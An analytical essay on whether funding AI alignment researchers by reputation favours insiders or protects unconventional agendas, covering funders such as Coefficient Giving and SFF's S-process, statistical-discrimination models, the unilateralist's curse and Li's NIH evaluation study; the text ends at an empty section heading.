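# Does funding alignment researchers on reputation favour insiders or protect unconventional research?

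## What it means to fund alignment researchers on reputation

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the work done outside the AI companies, and many of them decide on grants largely by what they already know about the applicant. In a typical case, a funder has enough money to pay one salary for one year and receives two applications. One comes from a writer whose posts on an alignment forum the funder has followed for three years. The writer's half-page plan is to keep thinking about how trained systems come to have goals and to write up whatever turns out to matter. The other application is a twelve-page plan from a stranger, with experiments, milestones and a budget for computing time.

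A funder who picks the writer is using reputation-based funding, which means deciding mainly on the applicant's reasoning, record and standing. Project review would probably favour the stranger, because it means deciding mainly on the written proposal, usually with a panel. The writer is an insider, someone the grantmaker, or a person the grantmaker trusts, already knows personally or from their writing. The stranger is an outsider, whom the grantmaker knows only from the application. Critics say reputation-based funding keeps money among the well connected, while defenders say it lets people pursue research that a panel would reject.

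Alignment researchers disagree about what a good plan looks like, so project review does not easily settle the case. Some examine the insides of trained networks to find out what those networks compute. Others change how systems learn, or work on mathematical theories of what an agent is, and some of the theorists doubt that experiments on present systems reveal much about far more capable ones. A reviewer from one camp can consider a perfectly executed project from another irrelevant. Outcomes are little help either, because the disaster that most worries these researchers, a permanent loss of human control over AI, has not happened, and nobody can look back and check whose work prevented it.

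In *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), Holden Karnofsky considered trust in people ideal for "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. He was writing about philanthropy in general, but at the time he signed off on grants at what is now Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. He thought that staff who must persuade a distant donor of a project's merits end up recommending what they can easily justify. He also thought that scoring systems tempt applicants to write for the scorers, and that they have trouble with work very different from what their designers anticipated.

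He acknowledged the drawbacks frankly. Deference leaves room for choosing on "relationships rather than merit", and he knew of no reliable way to judge people except by working with them for a long time. The second point seems to have larger implications than he drew from it. If long acquaintance is the only good evidence about a person, a funder has that evidence only for people it already knows, so even a scrupulous grantmaker with no favourites would feel surer of insiders.

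In practice the two methods mix. Karnofsky still wanted a project outline from the people he was betting on, but then preferred to give them the money without conditions. He was also trying out a rule for his own programme staff. He and the donor Cari Tuna should understand and be excited about at least half of a portfolio, see how another 40 per cent might excite someone with more context, and defer entirely to the staff on the remaining 10 per cent.

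### Four things that pass for reputation

A funder may favour a forum writer because they have read the writer's reasoning. From fifty posts, a funder can see how someone handles objections and whether they drop bad ideas, which a proposal rarely shows. Anyone can publish on a forum, so in principle a stranger can build this kind of reputation, but it takes years of spare time, and readers tend to find new writers through people they already follow.

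A researcher's reputation may instead rest on vouching, which is a trusted person's formal or informal recommendation, or on social ties such as friendship, a shared house or a former employer. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, and that these ties provide useful context as well as creating conflicts. Ties also shape who becomes a grantmaker. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and has helped several funds give money away, said in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that a rich donor has to entrust a fortune to somebody, cannot tell which hired stranger would take 5 per cent of it for themselves, and so chooses someone with whom they already have a strong relationship.

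Panels also consider credentials, meaning degrees, posts and publications. The US National Institutes of Health, Karnofsky's main example of funding by process, counts investigators' training and track records among its criteria. Karnofsky warned that a funder who simply looks for impressive people will tend to back those who have already succeeded, in fields that are already popular. Credentials can therefore help a well-qualified outsider without helping a strange idea get funded.

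Critics of funding on reputation have their strongest case when grants rest on personal ties or vouching, and defenders have theirs when the funder has read the researcher's reasoning. People arguing about "reputation" often conflate these cases. Proof that grantmakers favour their friends would not show that funding good writers is a mistake, nor does an excellent grant to a widely read blogger justify a grant to a flatmate.

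### Two claims that could turn out false

Critics claim that when two applicants would do equally good work, reputation-based funding gives the insider a better chance of a grant. Showing that most grants go to insiders doesn't establish this, because insiders may be better researchers on average or may apply more often. The claim would be less plausible if outsiders won grants as often as equally good insiders, or if grantmakers chose nearly the same people when applicants' names were hidden.

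Defenders of reputation-based funding claim that it pays for unconventional research agendas that project review would have turned down. An unconventional (or heterodox) agenda is one whose assumptions or methods most alignment researchers or academic reviewers do not share. The claim fails if the people who win grants on reputation mostly do the same kind of research as their colleagues, or if review panels would have funded the same agendas. Defenders do not have to show that the agendas were correct, although a donor will want to know whether any of them produced useful results.

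Funding on reputation can both favour insiders and protect unconventional research, because insiders may hold unorthodox views. The table shows what each side should expect from a funder who relies on reputation.

| | Conventional agenda | Unconventional agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Critics expect a grant even where an outsider with equal prospects fails. Defenders expect no advantage over a panel, which would pay too. | Critics expect a grant and credit the connection. Defenders expect a grant where a panel would refuse. |
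| Outsider | Critics expect a refusal where a panel might have paid. The defenders' claim implies nothing. | Critics expect a refusal. Defenders can offer protection only after a funder has come to know the applicant's reasoning. |

Critics and defenders of reputation-based funding both expect it to go to insiders with unconventional plans, so a list of such grants cannot decide between them. The best test of the critics' claim is how outsiders with conventional plans fare, because a panel could recognise the merits of their plans but the funder does not know them. To test the defenders' claim, one would want a panel to review the unconventional insiders' proposals too. Outsiders with unconventional plans are unlikely to be funded under either method, because the panel dislikes their plans and the funder does not know them. They can publish and become known, as a defender might point out,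 but reputation-based funding then protects them only once they are insiders, after years of unpaid work.

Whether an agenda counts as unconventional depends on who is judging it. A theory of agency may look bizarre to a machine-learning professor but ordinary to the people who award alignment grants. A funder who backs it protects it from academic opinion without going against their own circle. Backing an agenda which that circle thinks mistaken is a harder test, so citing only the easier cases does less than it seems to show that reputation-based funding protects unconventional research.

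### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles thirteen funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff find most grantees themselves. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator usually identifies a person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes up the idea for senior colleagues. The investigator then looks into the specific work and how the potential grantee would use grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Senior staff then decide, an outside partner completes the legal checks, and the investigator may follow the grant's progress.

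Although Coefficient scrutinises projects closely, reputation matters earlier for most of its grants, when the investigator decides whom to call. Researchers no investigator has heard of have to come in through an open call or application form, which is how Coefficient finds a minority of its grantees. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without the standard approval. Coefficient has recently moved towards seeking out more grantees itself. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff report closing an open call for proposals as they shifted towards strategy work and headhunting.

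The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 and later began making small grants to individuals. Anyone could apply, and mostly part-time managers judged the applications. The Transformative AI Fund, which succeeded it in August 2026, also makes early-stage grants from open applications, under one full-time head, Lowe Lundin. On Manifund, applicants post their proposals publicly, and "regrantors", individuals who each control a budget, decide for themselves what to fund. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that networks, location and expertise limit what any one grantmaker can see, so more grantmakers will notice more good people. This supports having many networks, but it helps a researcher who belongs to none of them only if a regrantor reads the public proposal.

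The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026. Manifund describes the fund as backing people rather than set projects, but applicants must still submit a CV and a proposal of one to three pages.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) dates from 2019 and directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. SFF has no standing panel. For each round it invites part-time recommenders, people who evaluate the applications, and combines their judgments by a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) set out the core of it when announcing a 2023 round, and the 2026 rules describe how an application gets in:

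1. An applicant fills in a form, which doubles as a request for a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that SFF makes outside the round. Approval of that request guarantees a place in the round. It comes from a Speculator, one of about 40 people whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls "trusted individuals", chosen by Tallinn or an SFF advisor. A recommender can add an application without this approval, but rarely does.
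2. For each application they evaluate, recommenders state how much each further dollar would be worth, which gives a curve that normally falls as the grant grows.
3. The recommenders meet, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.
4. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, a slice of money goes to whichever application that recommender's own curves rank highest at that point.
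5. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, to express how far they wish to defer to each, and can adjust the final amounts.

In an invented example of turn-taking, two recommenders each have $100,000 to direct in slices of $10,000. Both value a conventional project at 6 a slice, however much it receives. One also values an odd project at 10 for the first slice, 9 for the second, and one point less for each further slice, while the other values it at zero. If their scores are averaged, the odd project starts at 5, below the conventional project's 6, and gets nothing. Under turn-taking, the recommender who likes it gives it four slices, or $40,000, before another slice would be worth no more to them than one for the conventional project. That recommender is a champion, meaning an evaluator who rates a proposal far higher than the other evaluators do and can fund it alone.

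The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately favours what at least one recommender is excited to fund over what all of them like, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In that round, AI Safety Camp, a training programme, was recommended for $200,000, all of it from the three recommenders on one of the round's three tracks. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended for $667,000 although at least two recommenders publicly disowned it. SFF also ran a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves, and about a tenth of the recommended money came from it.

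The S-process protects an unusual project from the distaste of other recommenders, and its arithmetic doesn't require the champion to know the applicant. But a shortage of time favours applicants whom recommenders already know. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as a recommender four times, reported over 200 applications in the 2026 round, even after the Speculators had filtered them. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the expected commitment at 30 hours, which comes to nine minutes an application if divided evenly. He spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and had already evaluated many of the applicants, but still felt very short of time. In nine minutes, a recommender can recall an opinion of a familiar applicant but can't check a stranger's twelve-page application.

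The champion also has to be one of the recommenders, whom SFF and its funders select, and the funders make the final decision. They can reject a project for reasons that have little to do with the project itself. For example, according to Manifund, SFF withdrew a recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth in October 2026 over public statements that it found objectionable.

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, opens a version of the S-process to any funder willing to treat applications as confidential and likely to give at least $50,000. Funders rank projects, evaluators or both, and those who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Nobody can veto anyone else's grants. Habryka picks some evaluators and funders bring others, and evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons*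 (2026) advises donors that they can finish in two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, but should set aside about 10 hours if they must first work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 if they want to judge the projects directly.

Some of these thirteen funders share people and money. Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons, Mowshowitz has evaluated for SFF and Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz's money reaches researchers through Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons. A good opinion from one of these people may therefore give a researcher several chances at funding, but someone unknown to all of them has fewer than thirteen independent chances.

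## What simple models of selection predict

An outsider could do badly with all of these funders even if no grantmaker ever favoured a friend. Some simple models show why, and also why a panel can reject an unusual project that one of its members would gladly have funded. The models use imaginary applicants, so they show what follows from certain assumptions, which real funders may not meet.

### Unequal information

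Suppose insiders and outsiders are equally good. In both groups, the quality of the research an applicant would do has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The funder wants to support applicants whose research quality exceeds 1, but sees only an estimate, equal to the true quality plus a random error. The reliability of the estimates, r, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between applicants. Let r be 0.8 for insiders, whose posts the funder has read for years, and 0.3 for outsiders, whom the funder knows from one application.

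1. A careful funder discounts an unreliable estimate towards the average. Since the average is 0, an applicant's expected quality is r times the estimate. An estimate of 2 becomes 1.6 for an insider but only 0.6 for an outsider.
2. True quality has a variance of 1, which is a share r of the variance of the estimates, so the estimates have a variance of 1/r. Multiplying them by r multiplies their variance by r². Expected quality therefore has a variance of r and a standard deviation of √r, which is 0.894 for insiders and 0.548 for outsiders.
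3. The funder pays anyone whose expected quality exceeds 1. That bar lies 1/0.894, or 1.12, standard deviations above the mean for insiders, and 1.83 for outsiders.
4. In a normal distribution, about 13 per cent of cases lie beyond 1.12 standard deviations and about 3 per cent beyond 1.83.

Insiders win grants about four times as often as outsiders, although the funder holds everyone to the same standard. Excellent outsiders lose the most. An applicant with a true quality of 2, better than about 98 per cent of their peers, has a 93 per cent chance of a grant as an insider and a 19 per cent chance as an outsider.

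Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) summarises the standard model, from Aigner and Cain (1977), in which a rational selector treats people of equal expected ability alike and therefore treats people of equal true ability differently. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports that such a selector under-represents the candidates it can judge less precisely whenever it takes fewer than half of all candidates. A funder with enough money to fund most applicants would instead over-represent people it doesn't know, because it would need strong evidence to refuse anyone and has little evidence about strangers.

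These predictions assume that the funder discounts noisy estimates. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied a selector who takes the highest estimates without discounting, and found that the group with the noisier estimates gets more than its share of the places. With the numbers above, a funder who accepted everyone with a raw estimate over 1 would fund 29 per cent of outsiders and 19 per cent of insiders. The funded outsiders would have an average quality of 0.64, against 1.29 for the insiders. A grantmaker who didn't discount would therefore be too generous to outsiders with impressive applications. But grantmakers who think, as Karnofsky does, that only long acquaintance shows what a person is worth presumably do discount, and may discount too much.

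If the funder adds a bonus of 0.2 to every insider's expected quality out of friendship, the effective bar for insiders falls to 0.8, and 19 per cent of them get grants. The additional grantees have an average expected quality of about 0.9, only slightly below the funder's own standard. The harm to outsiders is larger if money is short. If the two groups are the same size and the funder can afford only the original number of grants, the bar rises for everybody, and the outsiders' success rate drops from 3.4 to 1.9 per cent.

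| Applicants | Reliability | Bar | Share funded | Chance of a grant at true quality 2 | Average quality of those funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 0.8 | 1 | 13% | 93% | 1.45 |
| Insiders with a friendship bonus | 0.8 | 0.8 | 19% | 98% | 1.29 |
| Outsiders | 0.3 | 1 | 3% | 19% | 1.22 |
| Outsiders after closer assessment | 0.6 | 1 | 10% | 66% | 1.37 |

A donor who checks whether funded insiders do worse work than funded outsiders could miss favouritism. In the table, funded insiders do better even with the bonus, because the funder picks out the very best insiders more accurately than the very best outsiders. To detect favouritism, the donor would have to compare the weakest people funded in each group, who are hard to identify from a list of grants.

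Favouritism and ignorance also need different remedies. Excluding friends from the decision would remove the bonus but leave the gap between 13 and 3 per cent, and if the funder lost the friends' knowledge, it would also choose worse insiders. Interviews or trial tasks that doubled the reliability of the funder's estimates of outsiders would triple the outsiders' success rate. Encouraging more outsiders to apply would not alone raise that rate. *Soft Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (2020) makes a similar point about recruiting committees that stop evaluating a candidate after a bad first impression. If their impressions of minority candidates are noisier, enlarging the pool without improving the evaluation may achieve nothing or backfire. The impressions may be noisier because the candidates use a "language", in a broad sense, that the committee knows less well. This may also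 affect an academic who writes to an alignment fund in the style of a machine-learning conference, or a forum writer who applies to a university panel.

Unknown theorists are probably at the greatest disadvantage. In the hiring model of *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), the extra noise in minority candidates' evaluations grows with the square of the weight that an employer puts on subjective impressions. An unknown researcher who runs experiments can show a funder code and results, but one with a new theory of agency can offer little except an argument, so the funder has to rely on subjective impressions of both the argument and the person.

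### Why rejected applicants stay unknown

So far the model has covered a single funding decision, but in practice grantees publish their work, meet people and apply again. Suppose that a funded year raises the reliability of the funder's estimate of an outsider's quality from 0.3 to 0.8. An outsider of quality 2 then has a 19 per cent chance of a first grant but, once funded, a better than 90 per cent chance of renewal. A rejected applicant of the same quality goes back to a day job, produces little research and faces much the same odds next year. After a few rounds, grantees do have better records, but the funder has no comparable record from the applicants it rejected.

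In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described a related process, drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for joint or simultaneous discoveries and unknown scientists too little. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He considered the laureates good witnesses because they had gained from the effect.

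According to Merton, the effect sustains itself through attention. Scientists expect an eminent colleague's paper to be important, so they read it carefully and get more out of it. He repeated a story about a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name. A committee of the British Association rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Funding follows a similar pattern, since centres with proven records receive far more resources and attract the most promising students.

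Merton saw a benefit in this too. He noted that any one chemist read about half of 1 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, and that a famous name helped a good idea get noticed. A recommender with nine minutes for each application needs a shortcut of this kind. But Merton's evidence was mostly interviews and anecdotes, and he admitted that almost nobody knew how often names swayed editors and referees. Researchers began to measure the effect in grant competitions only much later.

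A funder can break the loop with exploratory grants, which are small and serve mainly to find out how good someone is. For example, an outsider with an expected quality of 0.6 is 0.4 below the bar, so a three-month grant has an expected loss of 0.4 for a quarter of a year, or 0.1. If the work raises the reliability of the estimate to 0.8, the applicant has a 29 per cent chance of clearing the bar afterwards. Averaged over all cases, including the 71 per cent in which the funder stops, the chance to continue is worth about 0.13 for every later year of support, which makes up for the loss within a year. An insider with the same expected quality would be a worse choice for a trial because the funder has less left to learn. Even if three months revealed the insider's quality perfectly, the trial would be worth less than 0.05 a year.

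In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested this reasoning on applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They built one algorithm that picked the applicants most likely to be hired on past evidence, and a second that gave extra credit for uncertainty, so that between two equally promising applicants it picked the one with the less certain estimate. The firm's recruiters had given 9.4 per cent of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. This share fell to 4.2 per cent with the first algorithm and rose to 24.3 per cent with the second.

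Li and colleagues estimated that the firm would have hired 32 per cent of the people picked on past evidence and 27 per cent of those picked by exploration, compared with 10 per cent of those the recruiters chose. They had to estimate these rates because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done at interview. Exploration seems to have been a little less accurate in the short run than relying on past evidence, but much more accurate than the recruiters.

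An interview costs little and leads to a decision within weeks, whereas an alignment grant costs months of salary and its results may stay ambiguous for years. If three months of work raised the reliability of an outsider's estimate only from 0.3 to 0.4, the trial would be worth less than 0.02 a year, and the funder would need more than six years of follow-up support to recover the trial's cost. Exploratory grants therefore look best for outsiders with conventional agendas, whose first results a funder can judge. Someone trying to rebuild the theory of agency from scratch may have nothing intelligible to show after three months, and a funder would learn more from reading their old posts.

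### Averages and champions

Whether an unconventional agenda gets funded also depends on how a funder combines its evaluators' opinions. Suppose five evaluators score two projects out of 10. Project A gets five 6s, while project B gets 10, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The averages are 6 and 4.2, so a panel with money for one project funds A. If each evaluator controls a fifth of the money instead, four of them fund A and the one who gave B a 10 funds B, which gets a fifth of the total. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund have sometimes disagreed about this sharply.

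Under averaging, B's champion would have had to score it above 19 for B to beat A, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 10. That limit is part of the reason B loses. Suppose the champion thinks B could be worth 100, in units in which A is worth 6, and the other scores stay the same. B's average is then 22.2, and it wins easily. So a funder could give long shots a better chance just by asking evaluators how much a project is worth, with no upper limit, but it would have to guard against people who exaggerate to get their way.

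Venture capitalists face the same choice. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) found in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* that many prominent US firms will make an early-stage investment if one partner is enthusiastic, but require a majority or unanimity for later investments. The partners said they used the early-stage rule to "catch outliers".

In the later version of that paper, *Catching outliers*, Malenko and colleagues model partners who each see a different side of a project. An outstanding project may excel on one side and have flaws on others, so a lone enthusiast may have seen a real strength. Their champion rule is best only if project values are sufficiently heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest. Otherwise the firm does better by requiring more agreement. The value of alignment research may well be heavy-tailed,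 but this is a guess, because nobody can yet tell which work has reduced the risk of disaster.

A lone enthusiast may also be mistaken. Some science funders let a reviewer use a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, and the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer such a vote since 2017. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) examined the value of lone support using 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules, selected the top papers from each ranking, equal in number to 10 per cent of that year's acceptances, and compared their later citations.

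The papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the papers with one unusually keen reviewer, which did about as well as papers drawn at random. Wang also matched papers with identical average scores and found no clear difference in citations between those that at least one reviewer had rated above the acceptance line and those that no reviewer had.

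These results should make a funder less confident that a divided panel has found a neglected genius, but they aren't conclusive. Wang inferred support from scores, whereas a reviewer with a single ticket might save it for a project they have special knowledge of. The comparison also uses average citations, while champions are meant to catch the rare enormous success. The papers were also submitted to a mainstream conference, and an agenda that most of a field thinks is misguided will get few citations from that field for some time, even if it is right.

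Giving out more champion budgets helps an applicant only if the champions have different blind spots. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* compares funders with antivirus programs. Two programs that catch the same 90 per cent of viruses are no better than one, but two with unrelated weaknesses together catch 99 per cent. Suppose each of five champions has a 20 per cent chance of recognising a good applicant they don't know. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one recognises the applicant is 67 per cent. If all five know the same people and think alike, it remains 20 per cent.

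### The unilateralist's curse

The more people there are who can each fund a project alone, the more likely it is that one of them will fund a harmful one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want to serve the common good and can each take some step without the others' consent. Each estimates the step's value with a random error. If the step is harmful, one person who overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial will still take it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

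Suppose that a project has a true value of −1 and that funders' errors are normal, independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Each funder has a 0.159 probability of mistaking the project for a good one, so the probability that at least one of N funders pays for it is 1 − 0.841^N. That is about 50 per cent with four funders, 58 per cent with five and 89 per cent with thirteen. The thirteen funders that Manifund profiles overlap, so their errors are not fully independent, which gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse.

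The curse matters only for projects that can do harm. A useless project wastes only its own budget, but a project that publishes a dangerous method, or speeds up the AI capabilities that alignment researchers fear, affects people who never agreed to it. Other funders can't prevent that harm by refusing to fund the project.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share information, hold a vote or require a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each of two funders should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. In their five-person example, a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value. But a majority vote would also have rejected project B.

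A funder can avoid some of this conflict by asking about harm separately. Four low scores for B might mean that the evaluators think it is pointless or that they think it is dangerous, and only the second is a good reason to stop a colleague from funding it. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* similarly suggested that grantmakers agree not to fund projects they all consider harmful but otherwise follow their own worldviews. The rule would still fail if only one evaluator saw the danger, and the majority could use a vote on harm to block agendas it dislikes.

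Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most contemporaries would have stopped. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with his access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that history may remember the successes better than the failures, and that pressures to conform may have been strong enough to make the unilateralist's curse a useful counterweight. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to welcome unilateral action. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, and that it is wrong to think it afflicts anyone who can act alone.

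### Hits-based giving

The best-known defence of champions in this area of philanthropy is Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016), which also defends their friendships. It set out the thinking behind Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky argues roughly as follows.

1. A funder should maximise expected value. A million dollars that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths is worth the same as a million dollars with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000.
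2. A small number of enormous successes probably account for a large share of what philanthropy achieves, so a funder should accept many failures, even on grants that are more than 90 per cent likely to fail.
3. Philanthropists are better placed than governments or investors to back such projects, because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience.
4. Before they succeed, the best projects tend to lack strong evidence and to contradict experts or conventional wisdom. A funder who insists on evidence or agreement will miss them.
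5. A few deeply informed people should therefore make the decisions, and should give strong leaders money with few or no conditions. A compromise among many people may be reasonable but is unlikely to be extraordinary.
6. The people who know a field best have friends in it. A funder who excluded those friends would lose some of its best ideas, so it should tolerate the social ties and try to limit their effects.

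Karnofsky supports the claim about rare successes with Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, the conservative legal movement in the United States, and the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution. He acknowledges that he may be looking only at successes, but replies that few philanthropists were prominent enough to make such a list, so there can't be countless failures behind each success. This seems a fair reason to think that such successes occur. It is a weaker reason to think that a funder can pick them in advance, and he says himself that they are probably hard to predict.

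Coefficient Giving has also become less attached to long shots. Writing for the organisation in the Stanford Social Innovation Review after it changed its name, Alexander Berger recalled that he had expected the most cost-effective grants to be either very safe or very risky, but he now thinks they can lie anywhere in between. His change of view weakens any presumption that a strange idea deserves money because it is risky, though it does not refute the argument for hits-based giving.

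Most projects that look bad may really be bad, even if most great projects once looked bad too. Karnofsky warns that a funder with a superficial understanding will drift towards projects that others have turned down for good reasons. In his ideal case, a trusted specialist is excited about a person with an unusual approach and can show, when questioned, that they have already considered the objections. This protects against ignorance, but less well against a shared mistake, because a specialist who has spent years among an idea's supporters will have heard their answers to every objection.

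Karnofsky acknowledges that he shared a house with friends from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He writes that if he asked friends not to advise him or seek support, he would lose some of the people whose opinions he values most. He proposes instead to tell decision-makers about the ties, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such connections. Even then, he would sometimes recommend a grant that many of his friends strongly support but that hardly anyone outside their circle is interested in.

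The belief in rare successes can also be used to argue against this tolerance. If a few projects matter far more than the rest, overlooking one of them is a serious mistake, whether the applicant is a friend or a stranger. If a grantmaker's circle contains a fifth of the able people in a field and talent is spread evenly, four fifths of the best ideas lie outside the circle. Karnofsky weighs the harm of excluding friends but says much less about the harm of failing to find strangers.

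A defender of funding on reputation could answer that a stranger's brilliant, unconventional idea is hard to tell from the many bad ones, whereas a friend has had years to explain theirs. The first model supports this answer, since noise usually hides the merit of an outsider of quality 2. That is a good reason to listen to friends, but it is an equally good reason to spend money on learning about strangers.

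The essay treats letting a few champions decide and relying on people they know as parts of one approach, but a funder can do either without the other. For example, it could give each evaluator a separate budget but hide applicants' names. Project B's champion would then fund it whether an insider or an outsider had proposed it. The forum writer with the half-page plan would probably get nothing, because the case for funding them rested on years of posts that evaluators could no longer link to the application. This arrangement can therefore protect a strange project that can be described in a proposal, but it does little for someone who wants a year to think.

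A funder could also rely on reputation without champions, by having a committee score each applicant's standing and funding those with the highest average. A pleasant, moderately respected insider would then beat an applicant whom one member thought brilliant and the others thought a crank, and the members could hardly score a stranger. Such a fund would favour insiders and still turn down unconventional research.

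## What studies of science funding found

Economists and sociologists have tested parts of these models on real grants, mostly in medicine, where large public agencies keep records of both rejected and funded applicants. There seems to be no comparable controlled study of alignment grants. The medical evidence mostly concerns academics with conventional plans, so it bears more directly on the critics' claim about insiders than on the defenders' claim about unconventional agendas.

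### Favouritism and knowledge at the NIH

Danielle Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) found a way to separate favouritism from better information. It examined 93,558 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1992 and 2005, all for the R01, the standard grant for an American biomedical laboratory. An R01 averages $1.7 million over three to five years. A committee of about 30 scientists scores the applications, and the NIH funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out.

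Li treated a reviewer as linked to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH rules barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so the linked applicants were not the reviewers' close associates. Like the forum writer, they were insiders because someone on the panel had read their work.

Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so simply comparing linked and unlinked applicants would have been misleading. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting whom equal numbers of reviewers had cited, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and usually give the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members assess one or two. Permanent members therefore have more influence,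 but the two groups are much alike as scientists, and many people serve in both roles. The applicants Li compared had similar records, so if those cited by more permanent members did better, the link itself had probably helped them.

She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. R01 applicants usually describe research that is already well advanced, and they often publish it whether or not they win. Li looked for papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their later citations. She could then estimate an equation of roughly this form:

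chance of a grant = a + b × quality + c × link + d × link × quality

The term c measures favouritism, which raises a linked applicant's chances by the same amount however good the work is. Reviewers' knowledge is measured by d, since reviewers who understand an application better will reward strong work more and recognise weak work more often, so quality should matter more where there is a link.

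Li found that links between reviewers and applicants led to favouritism but also made committees more discerning. Through favouritism, each additional permanent reviewer with a link to an applicant raised that applicant's chances of funding by about 0.5 percentage points, as much as an extra 75 citations would have. An extra 100 citations' worth of quality raised the chances of applicants linked to a permanent reviewer by 1.09 percentage points, compared with 0.67 points for other applicants.

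She then estimated who would have won if committees had treated linked applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer papers and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), describes the advantage of expertise over bias as weak.

Li also compared applications that the same scientist had sent to different meetings. A better application was hardly more likely to succeed unless someone on the committee had cited the applicant. The model of unequal information predicts something similar, because a funder who can barely judge the quality of outsiders' work will treat their good and bad ideas much alike.

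The finding that links did more good than harm gives alignment funders only limited reassurance. The NIH had already excluded friends and colleagues, so Li's estimates don't cover a grantmaker who assesses a former housemate. The estimates also can't show whether the linked reviewers' advantage came from knowing the applicant or knowing the subject. If it came mostly from knowing the subject, an alignment funder could hide applicants' names and lose little, just as a bone marrow specialist can judge a bone marrow proposal with the name removed. The case for reputation-based funding depends on a good part of the advantage coming from years of following a particular person's reasoning.

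Li measured quality by citations, which also counts against unconventional agendas. If a committee funded a strange project that other scientists then ignored, the low citation count would make the decision look like a mistake. She partly addressed this by looking at very highly cited papers as well as averages, but even those papers depended on other scientists in the field being receptive to them.

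The choice of committee mattered more than the links. At the median committee, an application that was one standard deviation better was about 6 per cent more likely to win, and ignoring links would have lowered that figure to just under 5 per cent. At the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. An alignment funder with two or three evaluators can't average over 250 committees, so it has good reason to check whether those evaluators can pick good research.

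Beyond a certain point, favouritism also helps nobody. In Li's theoretical model, a committee that considers an adviser too partial stops listening, so even the excellent applications that the adviser understands best go unfunded. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li added that a student from a minority or a rural college may see a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it. Her data can't capture this loss, because these students never apply for funding.

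### Friends on the committee

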